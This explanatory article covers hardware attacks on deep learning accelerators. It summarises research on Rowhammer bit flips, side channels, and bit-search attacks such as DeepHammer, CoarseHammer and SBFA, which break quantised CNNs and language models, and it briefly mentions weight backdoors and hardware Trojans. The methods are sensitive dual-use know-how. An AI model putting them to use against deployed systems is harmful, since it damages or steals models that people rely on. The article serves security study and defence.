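# Hardware attacks on deep learning accelerators, and what model optimisation changes for the attacker

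## How accelerators run neural networks, and where an attacker can reach them

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its input numbers by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function to the next layer. Training sets the weights, which inference, the use of the finished model, then reads without changing. Matrix multiplication makes up most of the work in both phases, and a deep learning accelerator is a chip, or part of a chip, built to do it quickly. Graphics processors (GPUs) are the most familiar kind. Others include Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), accelerators built on FPGAs, which are chips with reconfigurable wiring, and the matrix unit inside Intel's server processors.

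A hardware attack on a deep learning accelerator bypasses software protections. The attacker either corrupts a number in the chip or its memory, or learns something from how long a computation takes, how much power it draws or what radiation it emits. Passwords, process isolation and encrypted files all assume that memory returns what a program wrote to it and that a program reveals only its output. Neither assumption quite holds for real hardware. Model optimisation, which reduces the computation or memory a model needs, changes which numbers are in memory and how long each input takes to process, and therefore what an attacker can damage or observe.

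### One layer, from memory and back

The first TPU, in Google's data centres since 2015, is a convenient example because Google published its design and it does little besides multiply matrices. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes a processor whose weights are stored in 8 GiB of DRAM, ordinary computer memory, next to it on the board. To run a layer, the chip reads a tile of 256 × 256 eight-bit weights (64 KiB) through a short queue and loads it into a grid of 65,536 multiply-add units, one weight per unit. The layer's inputs come from a 24 MiB on-chip buffer. The sums collect in 32-bit accumulators below the grid, a separate unit applies the nonlinear function, and the results return to the buffer as inputs for the next layer. After the last layer, the chip copies the output to the host server over PCIe, the standard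 bus for expansion cards.

Engineers call the grid a systolic array, because data moves through it in regular beats. *Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults on a Systolic Array* (2018) walks through the beats for a layer with N inputs and N outputs. In the first clock cycle the top unit of the first column multiplies the first input by its weight and hands the product down. In the next cycle the unit below multiplies the second input by its own weight, adds the product to what came from above, and hands the sum down again. After N cycles the bottom unit emits the layer's first output:

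y₁ = w₁₁a₁ + w₁₂a₂ + … + w₁ₙaₙ

where the a's are inputs and the w's are weights. The second column receives the same inputs one cycle later and produces y₂, and so on across the grid. A batch of B inputs takes 2N + B cycles in all. For a 256-wide grid and a batch of 200 that comes to 712 cycles for about 13 million multiplications. The arrangement also saves energy: reading a large on-chip memory costs far more power than arithmetic does, and here each input, once read, serves a whole row of units.

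Two features of this design help an attacker. The weights stay in external memory while the model is loaded, so one corrupted bit affects every later query until someone reloads the model. The schedule is also so regular that an attacker can estimate a layer's size from how long it takes to run. Newer chips are much larger but follow the same design. Google's current inference chip has 288 GB of external memory, 750 times its 384 MB of on-chip memory, so a large model's weights still have to be fetched from external memory (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026, *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*).

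### What the four kinds of hardware share and expose

A typical modern GPU has between 2,500 and 5,000 arithmetic units, according to Google Cloud's undated documentation page *TPU architecture*. Unlike the cells of a systolic array, these units fetch their operands from registers or shared memory for every calculation. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) describes the remaining layers of memory. Each group of cores has a small private cache, all groups use a common second-level cache, and beyond that is external memory, either GDDR (the graphics version of DRAM) or, in many server models, stacked high-bandwidth memory. Cloud operators can let several customers take turns on one GPU, and data from different customers may then end up in the same bank of the same memory chip. That makes the GPU the accelerator with the most shared parts. Researchers have extracted information from its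 caches, from delays when it switches between users, and from its radio emissions, according to the survey of side channels in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026).

TPU-style chips have fewer such parts. Software manages the on-chip memory, so there is no hardware cache for another user to probe, and a compiler fixes the order of operations in advance. Google Cloud customers get full control of a virtual machine attached to the TPU, and Google allots hardware in groups of chips or cores. These chips are instead exposed to an attacker who can hold a probe to them. They perform the same operations in the same order every time, so their power draw and electromagnetic emissions also repeat, which helps the attacker.

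On an FPGA, the customer decides what circuit the chip contains. Compilers such as FINN and AMD's Vitis AI generate the circuit from a quantised model. Some designs reuse the same hardware for each layer, while others arrange the layers as a pipeline. If an operator places two customers on one FPGA, each controls the hardware down to the wiring, which no GPU tenant can do. One attack in the survey by Mohammadi and colleagues uses this control to recover another customer's input data from power fluctuations on a cloud FPGA, without physical access.

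Intel's Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), which first appeared in the fourth generation of its Xeon server processors, put a matrix unit in the processor core rather than on a separate device. *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) gives the unit's peak rate as 1,024 multiply-adds per cycle. Any program that the operating system schedules on the same core uses the same matrix unit, in whatever power state the previous program left it. All cores share the last-level cache.

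### The optimisations and what each one saves

**Quantisation** stores a model's numbers in fewer bits. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, give the usual rule:

value = scale × (stored integer − zero point)

With a scale of 0.02 and a zero point of 0, the stored integer 5 stands for 0.1. A single scale may apply to a whole tensor (an array of numbers), one channel of it, or, in language models, a short block of consecutive integers. Eight-bit values take up a quarter of the space of 32-bit values. According to Jouppi and colleagues, an 8-bit integer multiplication also uses up to six times less energy and chip area than a 16-bit floating-point one, and an addition uses 13 times less energy and 38 times less area. Google's newest training chip supports 4-bit floating point, which doubles the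 throughput of its matrix unit.

Almost every quantised model has a few high-precision tensors, which are arrays left out of the quantisation. Software frameworks keep the biases (constants added to each output) as 32-bit integers or floating-point numbers, and language models usually keep their normalisation weights, which rescale the values passing between layers, in floating point. Rounding these few arrays would reduce accuracy and save very little.

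**Pruning** sets weights to zero so that the chip doesn't have to store or multiply them. Hardware handles zeros best when they follow a regular pattern. *Periodic Online Testing for Sparse Systolic Tensor Arrays* (2025) describes a grid in which pruning leaves at most two non-zero weights in every four. Each cell holds only those two and does two multiplications instead of the four a dense design would do. With zero-skipping, the chip checks at run time whether an operand is zero and skips the work if it is. This also helps with activations, the values passed between layers, because ReLU, a common nonlinear function, turns every negative number into zero. The amount of work skipped depends on how many zeros the input produces.

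**Early exit** attaches small classifiers to intermediate layers. If one classifier's confidence is high enough, the network returns its answer and skips the remaining layers. An input that exits after the fourth of twelve equal layers needs about a third of the computation of a full pass. Google, Meta, Amazon and Alibaba have all used networks that adapt their computation to the input in products, according to Kalyanapu and colleagues.

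A **mixture of experts** replaces one large block of a language model with several smaller ones, the experts, and a router that sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of them. If a model has eight experts and uses two per token, the experts do a quarter of the arithmetic that running all eight would take, but all eight still occupy memory.

**Key-value caching** avoids a different kind of repeated work. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each new token it needs two sets of intermediate results, called keys and values, for all the earlier ones. With a cache, the model computes each key-value pair only once. For a thousand tokens written from scratch, this cuts the number of pairs computed per layer from about half a million to a thousand. The cache takes up memory, and Google tripled the on-chip memory of its inference chip over the previous generation partly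 to fit more of the cache on the chip.

**Compilation** turns a model, written as a graph of operations in a framework such as PyTorch, into code for a particular chip. *Towards an Agile Design Methodology for Efficient, Reliable, and Secure ML Systems* (Dave, Marchisio and colleagues, 2022) lists operator fusion among the standard steps. The compiler merges a multiplication and the nonlinear function after it into one operation, so the chip doesn't have to write the intermediate array to memory and read it back. Compiled code also has a regular structure and sits in memory beside the weights, and either property may be useful to an attacker.

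**Power gating** switches off idle parts of a chip to stop their transistors from leaking current. *ReGate* (Xue and Huang, 2025) attributes 30% to 72% of the energy used by a busy TPU-style chip to this static loss. In the paper's simulations, fine-grained gating cut total energy by 15.5% on average and up to 32.8%, with a slowdown below 0.5%. However, a circuit that is off takes time to wake, so a program that needs it has to wait.

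**Sharing a chip between users** saves money, because few jobs keep a whole accelerator busy. Sharing methods differ considerably in how well they isolate users from each other. NVIDIA (2024) compares two of them in its Multi-Instance GPU user guide. The older one, Multi-Process Service, lets up to 48 programs run at once, but they share caches and memory bandwidth, and an error in one can affect the others. Multi-Instance GPU divides the hardware into at most seven instances, each with its own cache banks, memory controllers and paths to memory. A third method, time-slicing, gives each user the chip in turn.

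A plain dense network does the same multiplications for a photograph of a cat as for a medical scan, so an attacker can learn little about the input from its running time. Early exit, expert routing and zero-skipping remove this unintended protection because they make the amount or kind of work depend on the input.

### Faults

Fault injection means deliberately making hardware store or compute a wrong value. An attacker with physical access to the device can disturb its supply voltage, clock or temperature. An attacker who can only run software has to cause faults indirectly, and the best-studied method is Rowhammer.

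DRAM stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. To read a cell, the memory must first activate its whole row. The charge leaks over time, so the memory controller refreshes every row, at least once every 32 milliseconds in GDDR6. Activating a row many times in quick succession speeds up the leakage in the rows beside it. If a neighbouring cell loses enough charge before its next refresh, its bit flips. An attacker can therefore flip bits in a victim's data by repeatedly reading their own data in physically adjacent rows, without permission to read or write the victim's memory.

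Manufacturing progress has made bits easier to flip this way, because smaller cells packed closer together tolerate less disturbance. Lin and colleagues cite laboratory measurements in which the number of activations needed for a first flip fell from 139,000 in DDR3 memory to 10,000 in DDR4 and 4,800 in a low-power variant. However, only a sparse set of cells flips at all. Their positions differ from one memory module to the next, and so does the direction in which each cell flips, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. An attacker can therefore corrupt only data that is stored in one of these weak cells.

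Memory makers responded with target row refresh, a circuit inside the memory chip that looks for rows with suspiciously many activations and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only a limited number of rows, and published attacks get past it by overwhelming the tracker. A newer scheme, per-row activation counting, closes this gap by keeping a counter for every row and, as *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* (2026) explains, raising an alert when a counter passes a threshold. However, *From Fleet to Lab* (2026) reports that the scheme causes an average slowdown of 8.4%, even when there is no attack, and it is still optional in the DDR5 standard.

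The other defence, an error-correcting code (ECC), predates Rowhammer. It stores a few extra bits with each block of data, which let the memory repair one flipped bit in the block and detect two. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, give the probable layout on NVIDIA's workstation GPUs as one byte of code for every 16 bytes of data, or 6.25% extra memory. Three or more flips in the same block can cause an incorrect repair that goes undetected, and determined attackers can defeat ECC. Some users do without it. *GPUHammer* notes that Amazon's and Google's clouds let customers turn ECC off on rented GPUs. On GDDR-based GPUs, this recovers some speed and memory capacity.

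ECC in memory does not protect against errors in the multiply-add units. The classical remedy is to compute everything two or three times and compare the results. Dave and colleagues consider the overhead prohibitive for networks that already strain the hardware of small devices.

### What one flipped bit does

The damage from a flip depends heavily on the number format. Take the top bit of an 8-bit integer and the top exponent bit of a 16-bit floating-point number:

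| Format | Value before | Bits before | Bits after | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integer | 5 | 00000101 | 10000101 | −123 |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.5 | 0 01110 0000000000 | 0 11110 0000000000 | 32,768 |

In a signed 8-bit integer the top bit counts for −128, so setting it turns 5 into 5 − 128 = −123. At the scale of 0.02 used earlier, the weight moves from 0.1 to −2.46. That may do real harm, but no single flip can change a weight by more at that scale, since every other bit counts for less.

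A 16-bit floating-point number has a sign bit, five exponent bits and ten fraction bits. The exponent field of 0.5 contains 14, and the format subtracts 15, which gives 2⁻¹. Setting the top exponent bit adds 16 to the field, so the value becomes 2¹⁵ = 32,768. Every weight smaller than 1 in magnitude, apart from zero and the very smallest values, grows by the same factor of 65,536. A weight between 1 and 2 becomes infinity or "not a number". Multiplying one corrupted weight by its input can produce a value that outweighs all the others in its sum, and every later layer then uses the corrupted result. Quantisation therefore limits the damage from random flips, at least in the parts of a model that are quantised.

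### Side channels

A side channel leaks information through something other than a program's output. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (Méndez Real and Salvador, 2021) attributes physical side channels to transistor switching. The number of transistors that switch at a given moment depends on the data and affects the chip's power draw and electromagnetic emission. Logical side channels include the time a layer takes, the cache lines it accesses and the addresses it sends to memory, all of which reveal information whatever values the layer processes.

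Attackers usually recover weights from power measurements by testing guesses. The attacker feeds the device known inputs and records its power draw, then guesses a value for one weight and predicts how the power draw should vary if that value is right. After repeating the prediction for other values, the attacker keeps the one whose prediction correlates best with the recording and moves on to the next weight. Quantisation makes this easier because an 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values.

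How much effort this takes depends on what the attacker wants to know, as two laboratory attacks in the survey by Mohammadi and colleagues show. BarraCUDA recovered weights from the radio emissions of an NVIDIA Jetson Nano, a small commercial GPU board, but needed some 15 million recordings, taken over ten days with a probe right next to the chip. Cache Telepathy used a program on the same CPU as the victim, with no probe. The program monitored which routines of a common matrix library the victim used, and this cut the possible architectures for VGG-16, a well-known image classifier, from 5.4 trillion to 16. Architecture is easier to recover because it shows in coarse patterns that other software on the same CPU can detect, while the millions of weights are far better hidden.

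### Where the attacker stands, and to what end

An attacker with physical access can do the most. Anyone can buy or open up a smart camera, drone or car that contains an accelerator, and makers often want to keep the model from the device's owner. Besides power and radiation, the attacker can exploit the bus between processor and accelerator. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) describes the Hermes attack, in which someone with access to the machine reconstructs an entire model from unencrypted PCIe traffic.

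A co-tenant attacker has only an ordinary account and a program on the same chip or server, and typically uses Rowhammer or cache timing. The attacker must first get a program running on the victim's machine. Hardware partitioning, such as NVIDIA's, makes the attack harder because the two users no longer share caches or memory controllers. Much of the research on GPUs assumes time-slicing, in which users do share them.

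Suppliers can attack before the victim runs anything. A model supplier can plant a backdoor in the weights, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition the supplier chooses, without access to the victim's hardware. A chip supplier can add a hardware Trojan, a small hidden circuit that alters results when triggered. On FPGAs, the Trojan may instead come from the software tools that turn models into circuits. *FINN-Tro* (2026) points out that these tools generally lack a robust check that the circuit still computes what the model does. A Trojan inserted at that stage leaves the model file unchanged, so a checksum of the file will not detect it. Counterfeit chips are another supply-chain risk. Osborne (2026), in *AI's hidden attack surface*, lists them among security managers' current worries, along with attacks that bypass server firmware protections.

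The last position is a compromised server, which an attacker can reach through firmware. An attacker who controls the operating system can usually just copy the weights out of memory. Side channels become useful again when the memory is encrypted, because the addresses that the accelerator reads and writes remain visible. The accelerator writes each layer's output to memory and soon reads it back, so the pattern of addresses reveals the boundaries between layers even if the values are unreadable.

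An attacker's crudest goal is to break the model, which usually means reducing it to random-guess accuracy, the score of a model that has lost all useful information about its inputs (10% for ten equally common classes, 25% for four-way multiple choice). Steering the model is harder, because it has to go wrong on the inputs the attacker cares about and behave normally on the rest to avoid detection. Attackers may also want to steal the architecture, the weights or both, because training a model is expensive. Mohammadi and colleagues cite estimates of over $100 million for one on the scale of GPT-4. The remaining goal is to learn about data, either the input a user has just sent, such as a medical image, or whether a particular record was in the training set. The second is called membership inference, and it usually works because models tend to assign higher confidence to examples they were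 trained on.

Published attacks also differ in how much they assume the attacker knows. Méndez Real and Salvador use the standard labels. A white-box attacker knows the model and its training data completely, a black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, and a grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, perhaps the architecture without the weights. To judge a claim that flipping a few bits ruins a model, a reader needs to know which of these attackers chose the bits. An attacker's label can also change during an attack, because achieving one goal can help with another. Abumandour and colleagues, who aim to break models, assume that their attacker has already recovered the victim model's architecture, through a side channel or the query interface, before flipping any bits.

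## Bit flips in quantised weights: from the 2019 Bit-Flip Attack to CoarseHammer

An attacker who chooses which bit to flip can do more damage to a neural network than its tolerance of random errors suggests. Developers can prune large numbers of weights with little loss of accuracy, and *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which random errors in 2,600 of an image classifier's 2.5 million parameters (the weights and biases it learned in training) reduced its accuracy by no more than 5%.

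### Why one flip breaks a full-precision network

Hong and colleagues took 19 image classifiers that stored their parameters as 32-bit floating-point numbers, flipped one bit at a time and measured the accuracy after each flip. They counted a parameter as vulnerable if flipping any one of its bits cut the model's accuracy by more than a tenth. In the smallest models they tested every bit of every parameter. Doing the same for VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, would have taken 942 days, so for the largest models they sampled 20,000 parameters and flipped only the top exponent bit. In 18 of the 19 models, between 40% and 51% of the parameters were vulnerable. All 19 had at least one parameter in which a single flip cut accuracy by more than 90%.

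As in the earlier 16-bit example, the damage comes from the top exponent bit. The 32-bit format has a wider exponent, so setting that bit turns 0.15625 into about 5 × 10³⁷. Only flips from 0 to 1 did serious damage, because nearly all weights lie between −1 and 1, where the top exponent bit is already 0. A flip from 1 to 0 elsewhere in the exponent moves the weight closer to zero.

ReLU protected about half the parameters. It replaces negative sums with zero, so a weight that becomes hugely negative usually has no effect beyond the next step. Replacing ReLU with a variant that lets negative values through raised the vulnerable share in one small digit recogniser from 50% to 99%.

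They also simulated Rowhammer, using a published database of the bits that flip in 12 real memory set-ups. The simulated attacker could not control where in the victim program the flips landed. The attack seriously damaged VGG-16 in an average of 15.6 out of 25 runs per set-up, with a range from 1 run to 24 in the most vulnerable memory. Only 6 of the 300 runs crashed the program, because the model took up most of its memory and the flips seldom hit anything else that mattered.

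A single bit flip can change an 8-bit integer by at most 128 steps, so quantisation appeared to protect models against these attacks. Hong and colleagues repeated the full bit-by-bit test on LeNet-5, a digit recogniser with about 62,600 parameters. In floating point, 49% of its parameters were vulnerable. With 8-bit integers, none were, and accuracy was 99.03%, compared with 99.24% in floating point. The result is sound, but it covers only single flips in one very small network, with the parameters in every layer converted to 8-bit integers. Later attacks used several flips, and then targeted parameters that most quantised models do not convert.

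### Progressive bit search

Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, first confirmed that quantisation protects against random bit flips. They flipped 100 random bits in an 8-bit version of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and it lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. In the floating-point version, one random flip of a top exponent bit was enough to ruin the model. They then asked how much damage a few carefully chosen flips could do to the quantised version.

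Their method, progressive bit search, assumes a white-box attacker who has a copy of the model and a small batch of inputs, 128 or 256 images in the experiments. The attacker doesn't need the correct labels, because the undamaged model's own answers serve as the reference. A loss function measures how far the damaged model's answers depart from them. Its gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes, and training software computes it for all weights in one pass. The value of a weight depends on its bits in a simple way, so the gradient for bit i follows directly:

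gradient for bit i = gradient for the weight × scale × 2ⁱ

For the top bit of an 8-bit integer, the last factor is −128. In the earlier example, flipping this bit took a weight from 0.1 to −2.46, a change of −2.56. If the gradient for the weight is −0.5, the loss should rise by about 0.5 × 2.56 = 1.28. Flipping the lowest bit would change the weight by −0.02 and raise the loss by about 0.01.

Gradients give only a rough estimate of how much a flip will raise the loss, because they describe small changes and flipping a weight's top bit is a large one. The search therefore tests the bit with the largest gradient in each layer by flipping it, measuring the actual loss and restoring it. It then makes the most damaging of these flips permanent and recomputes the gradients on the damaged model before repeating the process, because each flip changes which bit would do the most harm next.

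Working entirely in software, Rakin and colleagues flipped 13 of ResNet-18's 93 million bits and cut its accuracy from about 70% to 0.1%, the level of random guessing among 1,000 classes. The deeper ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 took 11 flips each, and the older AlexNet took 17. These counts are medians of five trials. The damage builds up as it passes through the layers. In a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, 20 flips in the first layer cut accuracy to 10%, while 20 in the last layer left it at 85%.

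Using fewer bits per weight gave no consistent protection. On CIFAR-10, the attack on the 20-layer ResNet needed a median of 10 flips with 8-bit weights, 11 with 6-bit and 7 with 4-bit. For the 56-layer version, the medians were 18, 17 and 21. Rakin and colleagues also tried to make a network resistant by training it with one damaging flip per batch, but this failed too because the search always found other damaging bits among the 93 million.

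### DeepHammer: the search on real memory

A search in software can flip any bit, but Rowhammer can flip only bits stored in weak memory cells. In *DeepHammer*, Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020) first profiled the memory to find its weak cells, then restricted the search to bits that could flip in those cells. They carried out the attack on a desktop computer with an Intel i7-3770 processor and DDR3 memory, an older generation.

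Across 12 combinations of network and dataset, covering images and spoken commands, the search found sets of 2 to 24 bit flips that brought accuracy close to or below random guessing. Two flips cut the ImageNet accuracy of MobileNet-V2, a compact network for phones, from 72% to 0.19%. Because of the memory's limits, ResNet-18 needed 24 flips instead of the 13 found by the unrestricted search, and ResNet-50 needed 23 instead of 11. Hammering the 13 bits chosen for VGG-16 took 66 seconds. All the attacks finished within ten minutes, not counting the profiling, which took about five hours for each of the memory's 16 banks.

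Yao and colleagues also had to flip only the chosen bits, because they found that extra flips reduced the damage. Their memory was unusually vulnerable to bit flips, with some 600,000 flippable bits. To see how the attack would do on less vulnerable modules, they reran the search with random samples of those bits. With a sample of one in a thousand, the accuracy of AlexNet and VGG-11 still collapsed, but that of VGG-16 and the 20-layer ResNet did not.

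DeepHammer showed that bit flips can make a quantised network fail on physical hardware, though under demanding conditions. The attacker, who could read the victim's model file, had to know every weight, hold some test data and have weak cells in the right places. If the owner updated the weights before the attacker flipped the chosen bits, those bits were useless.

### CoarseHammer: the numbers that quantisation leaves out

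In 2026 Abumandour and colleagues presented CoarseHammer, an attack that doesn't need the weights, test data or exact bit flips. It targets the high-precision tensors, mainly biases and normalisation weights. Earlier searches like DeepHammer's concentrated on the 8-bit weights, which make up nearly the whole model.

In ResNet-18, flipping one random bit in a high-precision tensor lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, compared with 0 for an 8-bit tensor. A typical high-precision flip also changed 54% of the network's activations by more than a tenth, compared with 1% for a flip in the 8-bit weights. Across six image and speech networks, the mean squared change in the final outputs was 65 to 12,000 times as large for a flip in a typical bias tensor as for one in a typical weight tensor.

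The arithmetic of integer networks explains the gap. A layer multiplies 8-bit inputs by 8-bit weights and collects the products in a 32-bit sum, to which it adds the bias. To avoid a conversion, the software stores the bias as a 32-bit integer at the same scale as the sum, which is the product of the weight scale and the input scale. If these are 0.02 and 0.05, the bias has a scale of 0.001, and flipping its bit k changes its value by

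0.001 × 2ᵏ

For bit 20, that is about 1,049. A single bit flip in an 8-bit weight with a scale of 0.02 can change the weight by at most 2.56.

The layer then converts its result back to 8 bits. At an output scale of 0.05, the 8-bit range spans 12.75 units. A flip in bit 14 or above shifts the bias by at least 16.4, which pushes the output to one end of the range whatever the input was. In this example, 18 of the bias's 32 bits have that effect, so the attacker doesn't need to pick the worst one. In a convolutional neural network (CNN), the usual design for images, one bias applies to a whole channel, meaning one feature that the layer computes at every position in the image. A single flip can therefore hold the whole channel at one value for every image.

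CoarseHammer's attacker knows the model's architecture, including the bit width and size of each tensor. The attacker doesn't need to know the values in the tensors, because flipping bit k changes any stored integer by 2ᵏ, either up or down.

In the first full test, Abumandour and colleagues assumed that the attacker could flip any bit in the target tensors, and chose the bits at random. They tested six CNNs with 22,600 to 23.5 million parameters and four language models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion. They ran the attack in software 1,000 times per model, with at most 32 flips per run for a CNN and 64 for a language model. Accuracy fell to the level of random guessing in at least 89.8% of runs for every CNN and at least 81.5% for every language model. The most resistant CNN was ResNet-50, with a median of 14 flips in successful runs, and the most resistant language model was Qwen2.5-1.5B, with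 24. Language models need more flips because their normalisation weights are floating-point numbers, and flips in the fraction bits have little effect.

For comparison, the researchers also flipped up to 64 bits chosen at random from all the parameters. On most models the median accuracy barely changed. The 8-bit tensors hold 90.3% to 99.8% of the CNNs' parameter bits and over 99.96% of the language models', so a random flip almost always hits an unimportant bit. The exception was DS-CNN, a speech-command network with almost a tenth of its bits in high-precision tensors. Random flips reduced it to random-guess accuracy in a third of the runs. These results are consistent with the belief that quantisation protects against random faults, but only for models with a small share of high-precision bits.

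### The odds of finding a usable bit

An attack that can use a flip in any bit of a tensor gains the most from that flexibility on memory where few cells can flip. Suppose the attacker has profiled 1 GiB of memory, which is m = 262,144 pages of 4 KiB each, and only 0.01 bits per million are flippable, so each cell is flippable with probability p = 10⁻⁸. Such a module is very robust, with about 86 weak cells in the whole 1 GiB.

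An attacker who needs one exact bit has to find a physical page with a weak cell at precisely that position. Each page offers one chance, and the probability that any of them qualifies is roughly

m × p = 262,144 × 10⁻⁸ ≈ 0.0026

Attackers who use a bit search usually need several bits. If r bits lie on r different pages of the model, the attacker has to divide the profiled pages among them, and every one of the bits has to find a match:

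P(r exact bits) ≈ (m × p / r)ʳ

For two bits, this probability is less than two in a million. Earlier work reported an average of 28 flips for the 20-layer ResNet, and the probability for 28 exact bits is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹³.

Now let the attacker accept any bit in the high-precision tensors. Say these tensors contain L bits spread over C pages of the model. A profiled page then offers L/C chances on average instead of one, and the attack finds nothing only if every chance fails:

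P(at least one useful bit) = 1 − (1 − p)^(m × L / C)

Abumandour and colleagues calculate values between 0.948 and 1.000 for the six CNNs. The lowest value corresponds to about 1,130 useful bits per page, or 3.4% of the page. About 35 biases of 32 bits each contain that many bits, which explains how such small tensors can be a large target.

The calculation assumes that weak cells are spread evenly and that the attacker can match any page of the model with any suitable page of memory. It also ignores the direction of flips. A cell that can only turn 0 into 1 cannot change a bit that is already 1, so the real odds would be somewhat lower for both kinds of attack. The calculation gives only the chance of landing one flip, and one flip may not be enough to break the model.

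In simulations of whole attacks on memory with 0.01 flippable bits per million, CoarseHammer reduced models to random-guess accuracy in up to 84% of runs. Three other attacks never did so on that memory: DeepHammer, the original progressive search, and B3FA, which was given 90% of the weight bits. DeepHammer did flip bits, and at the two lowest rates of flippable bits it flipped more than CoarseHammer, but these were in 8-bit weights, where each flip did less harm. Under a looser criterion, the loss of a tenth of the original accuracy, DeepHammer outperformed CoarseHammer in 4 of 24 combinations of model and memory.

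### The attack on a real server

Abumandour and colleagues also carried out CoarseHammer in full on an Intel Kaby Lake server with two 8 GB Samsung DDR4 modules, which have the target row refresh circuit described earlier. The attacking program ran without special privileges or access to the model file. As a standard security measure, the operating system put the victim's data at different addresses on each model load. The attacker profiled 256 MiB of memory beforehand and arranged for parts of the model to occupy 32 of the pages with weak cells. The table gives the mean number of flips in target tensors per load and the median accuracy afterwards.

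| Model | Task | Accuracy before | Random guess | Flips landed | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-8 | Small images | 78.0% | 11.2% | 3.0 | 11.1% |
| ResNet-18 | Small images | 95.9% | 11.2% | 13.9 | 10.1% |
| ResNet-50 | Small images | 96.1% | 11.2% | 10.0 | 13.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | Small images | 82.2% | 11.2% | 2.5 | 11.5% |
| MobileNetV1 | Person in image or not | 85.4% | 50.0% | 5.3 | 50.2% |
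| DS-CNN | Spoken commands | 92.0% | 9.6% | 2.4 | 9.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Multiple-choice exam | 62.2% | 25.0% | 128.5 | 25.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Multiple-choice exam | 56.5% | 25.0% | 124.8 | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Multiple-choice exam | 60.4% | 25.0% | 129.7 | 25.0% |
| Phi-4-Mini | Multiple-choice exam | 63.3% | 25.0% | 129.7 | 25.0% |

(Random-guess accuracy here is the score for always giving the most common answer, so it can differ slightly from one divided by the number of classes.)

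The attack took 24 to 32 seconds after profiling. Some flips landed outside the model's parameters, and fewer than 3% of runs crashed the victim program.

This is strong evidence that an attacker can break a quantised model on physical hardware without knowing its weights, but weaker evidence about memory with few flippable bits. The server's memory had 37.4 flippable bits per million, about 3,700 times the rate in the calculation above. At that rate, the same formula gives a probability of about 0.91 for a single exact bit in 256 MiB. Only simulations support CoarseHammer's advantage on modules that seldom flip.

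The victim programs in this test kept their models in the server's main memory. Rowhammer also works on some GPU memory, but it can't reach biases that an accelerator stores on the chip. Abumandour and colleagues note that other researchers have caused faults in on-chip memory with lasers and with a neighbouring user's circuit on a shared FPGA.

### Why lower precision and fine-tuning do not stop it

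When a developer moves from 8-bit to 4-bit weights, the biases remain 32-bit integers because the layer still sums its products in 32 bits. In language models, the compressed formats likewise leave the normalisation weights in floating point. CoarseHammer reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing in 94.6% to 98.7% of runs on two ResNets with 6-bit and 4-bit weights, and in 96% of runs on two compressed versions of Llama-3.2-3B. These were software tests on unpruned models, and they assumed that every chosen bit would flip.

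Fine-tuning, or further training on new data, defeats a bit search because the search depends on the exact weights. CoarseHammer depends on the sizes and formats of the tensors, which fine-tuning does not change. Fine-tuning could still help the defender by correcting a damaged bias before the next flip. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned the six CNNs for 50 epochs, or passes through the training data, and flipped up to four bits at the start of each epoch. Training changed as many as 40% of the 8-bit weights, but every run on four of the models still fell to random-guess accuracy, after a median of at most 18 flips.

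The two larger ResNets recovered some accuracy between flips. Accuracy fell to the level of random guessing in 92% of runs on ResNet-18, but in only 44% on ResNet-50. After 50 epochs, mean accuracy had still fallen from around 95% to 16.4% on ResNet-18 and 24.6% on ResNet-50. Continued training therefore slows the damage in some networks, but an attacker who can keep flipping bits lowers accuracy faster than training restores it.

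### Language models: one flip, or an answer that never ends

Large language models might seem harder to break, because they have far more parameters over which to spread the damage. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, looked for single flips that would ruin one anyway. Their white-box attacker ranks each parameter by a score:

score = size of the gradient × largest change one flip can make within the layer's normal range

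The search keeps flipped weights within the normal range because a weight of 10³⁷ would be easy for a defender to spot and might crash the program with an invalid number before the attacker gained anything. It skips parameters whose score cannot reach the top 100, so it computed only 15,569 scores for Qwen3-14B, which has some 14 billion parameters. It then tried each of the 100 best flips on the model. The whole process took 18 minutes on one NVIDIA A100 GPU.

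The test covered seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on two benchmarks, a multiple-choice exam and a sentiment test. In 16-bit floating point, one bit flip pushed every model below random-guess accuracy on both, in most cases to 0%. Guessing would score 25% on the exam and 50% on the sentiment test, so the damaged models had evidently stopped giving usable answers. Quantisation made the attack slightly harder. When the attacker could flip only 8-bit weights, one flip was enough in 11 of 14 cases, and the other three took between three and seven. In Llama-3.1-8B, flipping any one of 52 bits ruined exam accuracy in floating point, compared with two bits in its 8-bit weights.

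Once the attacker could also target the floating-point tensors left in the 8-bit models, the protection disappeared and one flip sufficed in all 14 cases. This agrees with the CoarseHammer results, although the *SBFA* attacker reads the whole model and picks a single bit, while the CoarseHammer attacker reads nothing and needs a couple of dozen random flips. The *SBFA* figures are the best of three runs, scored on only 100 examples, with the flips made in software. They are evidence that such bits exist, but an attacker on real memory would still need a weak cell under one of them, and the odds of hitting an exact bit are poor.

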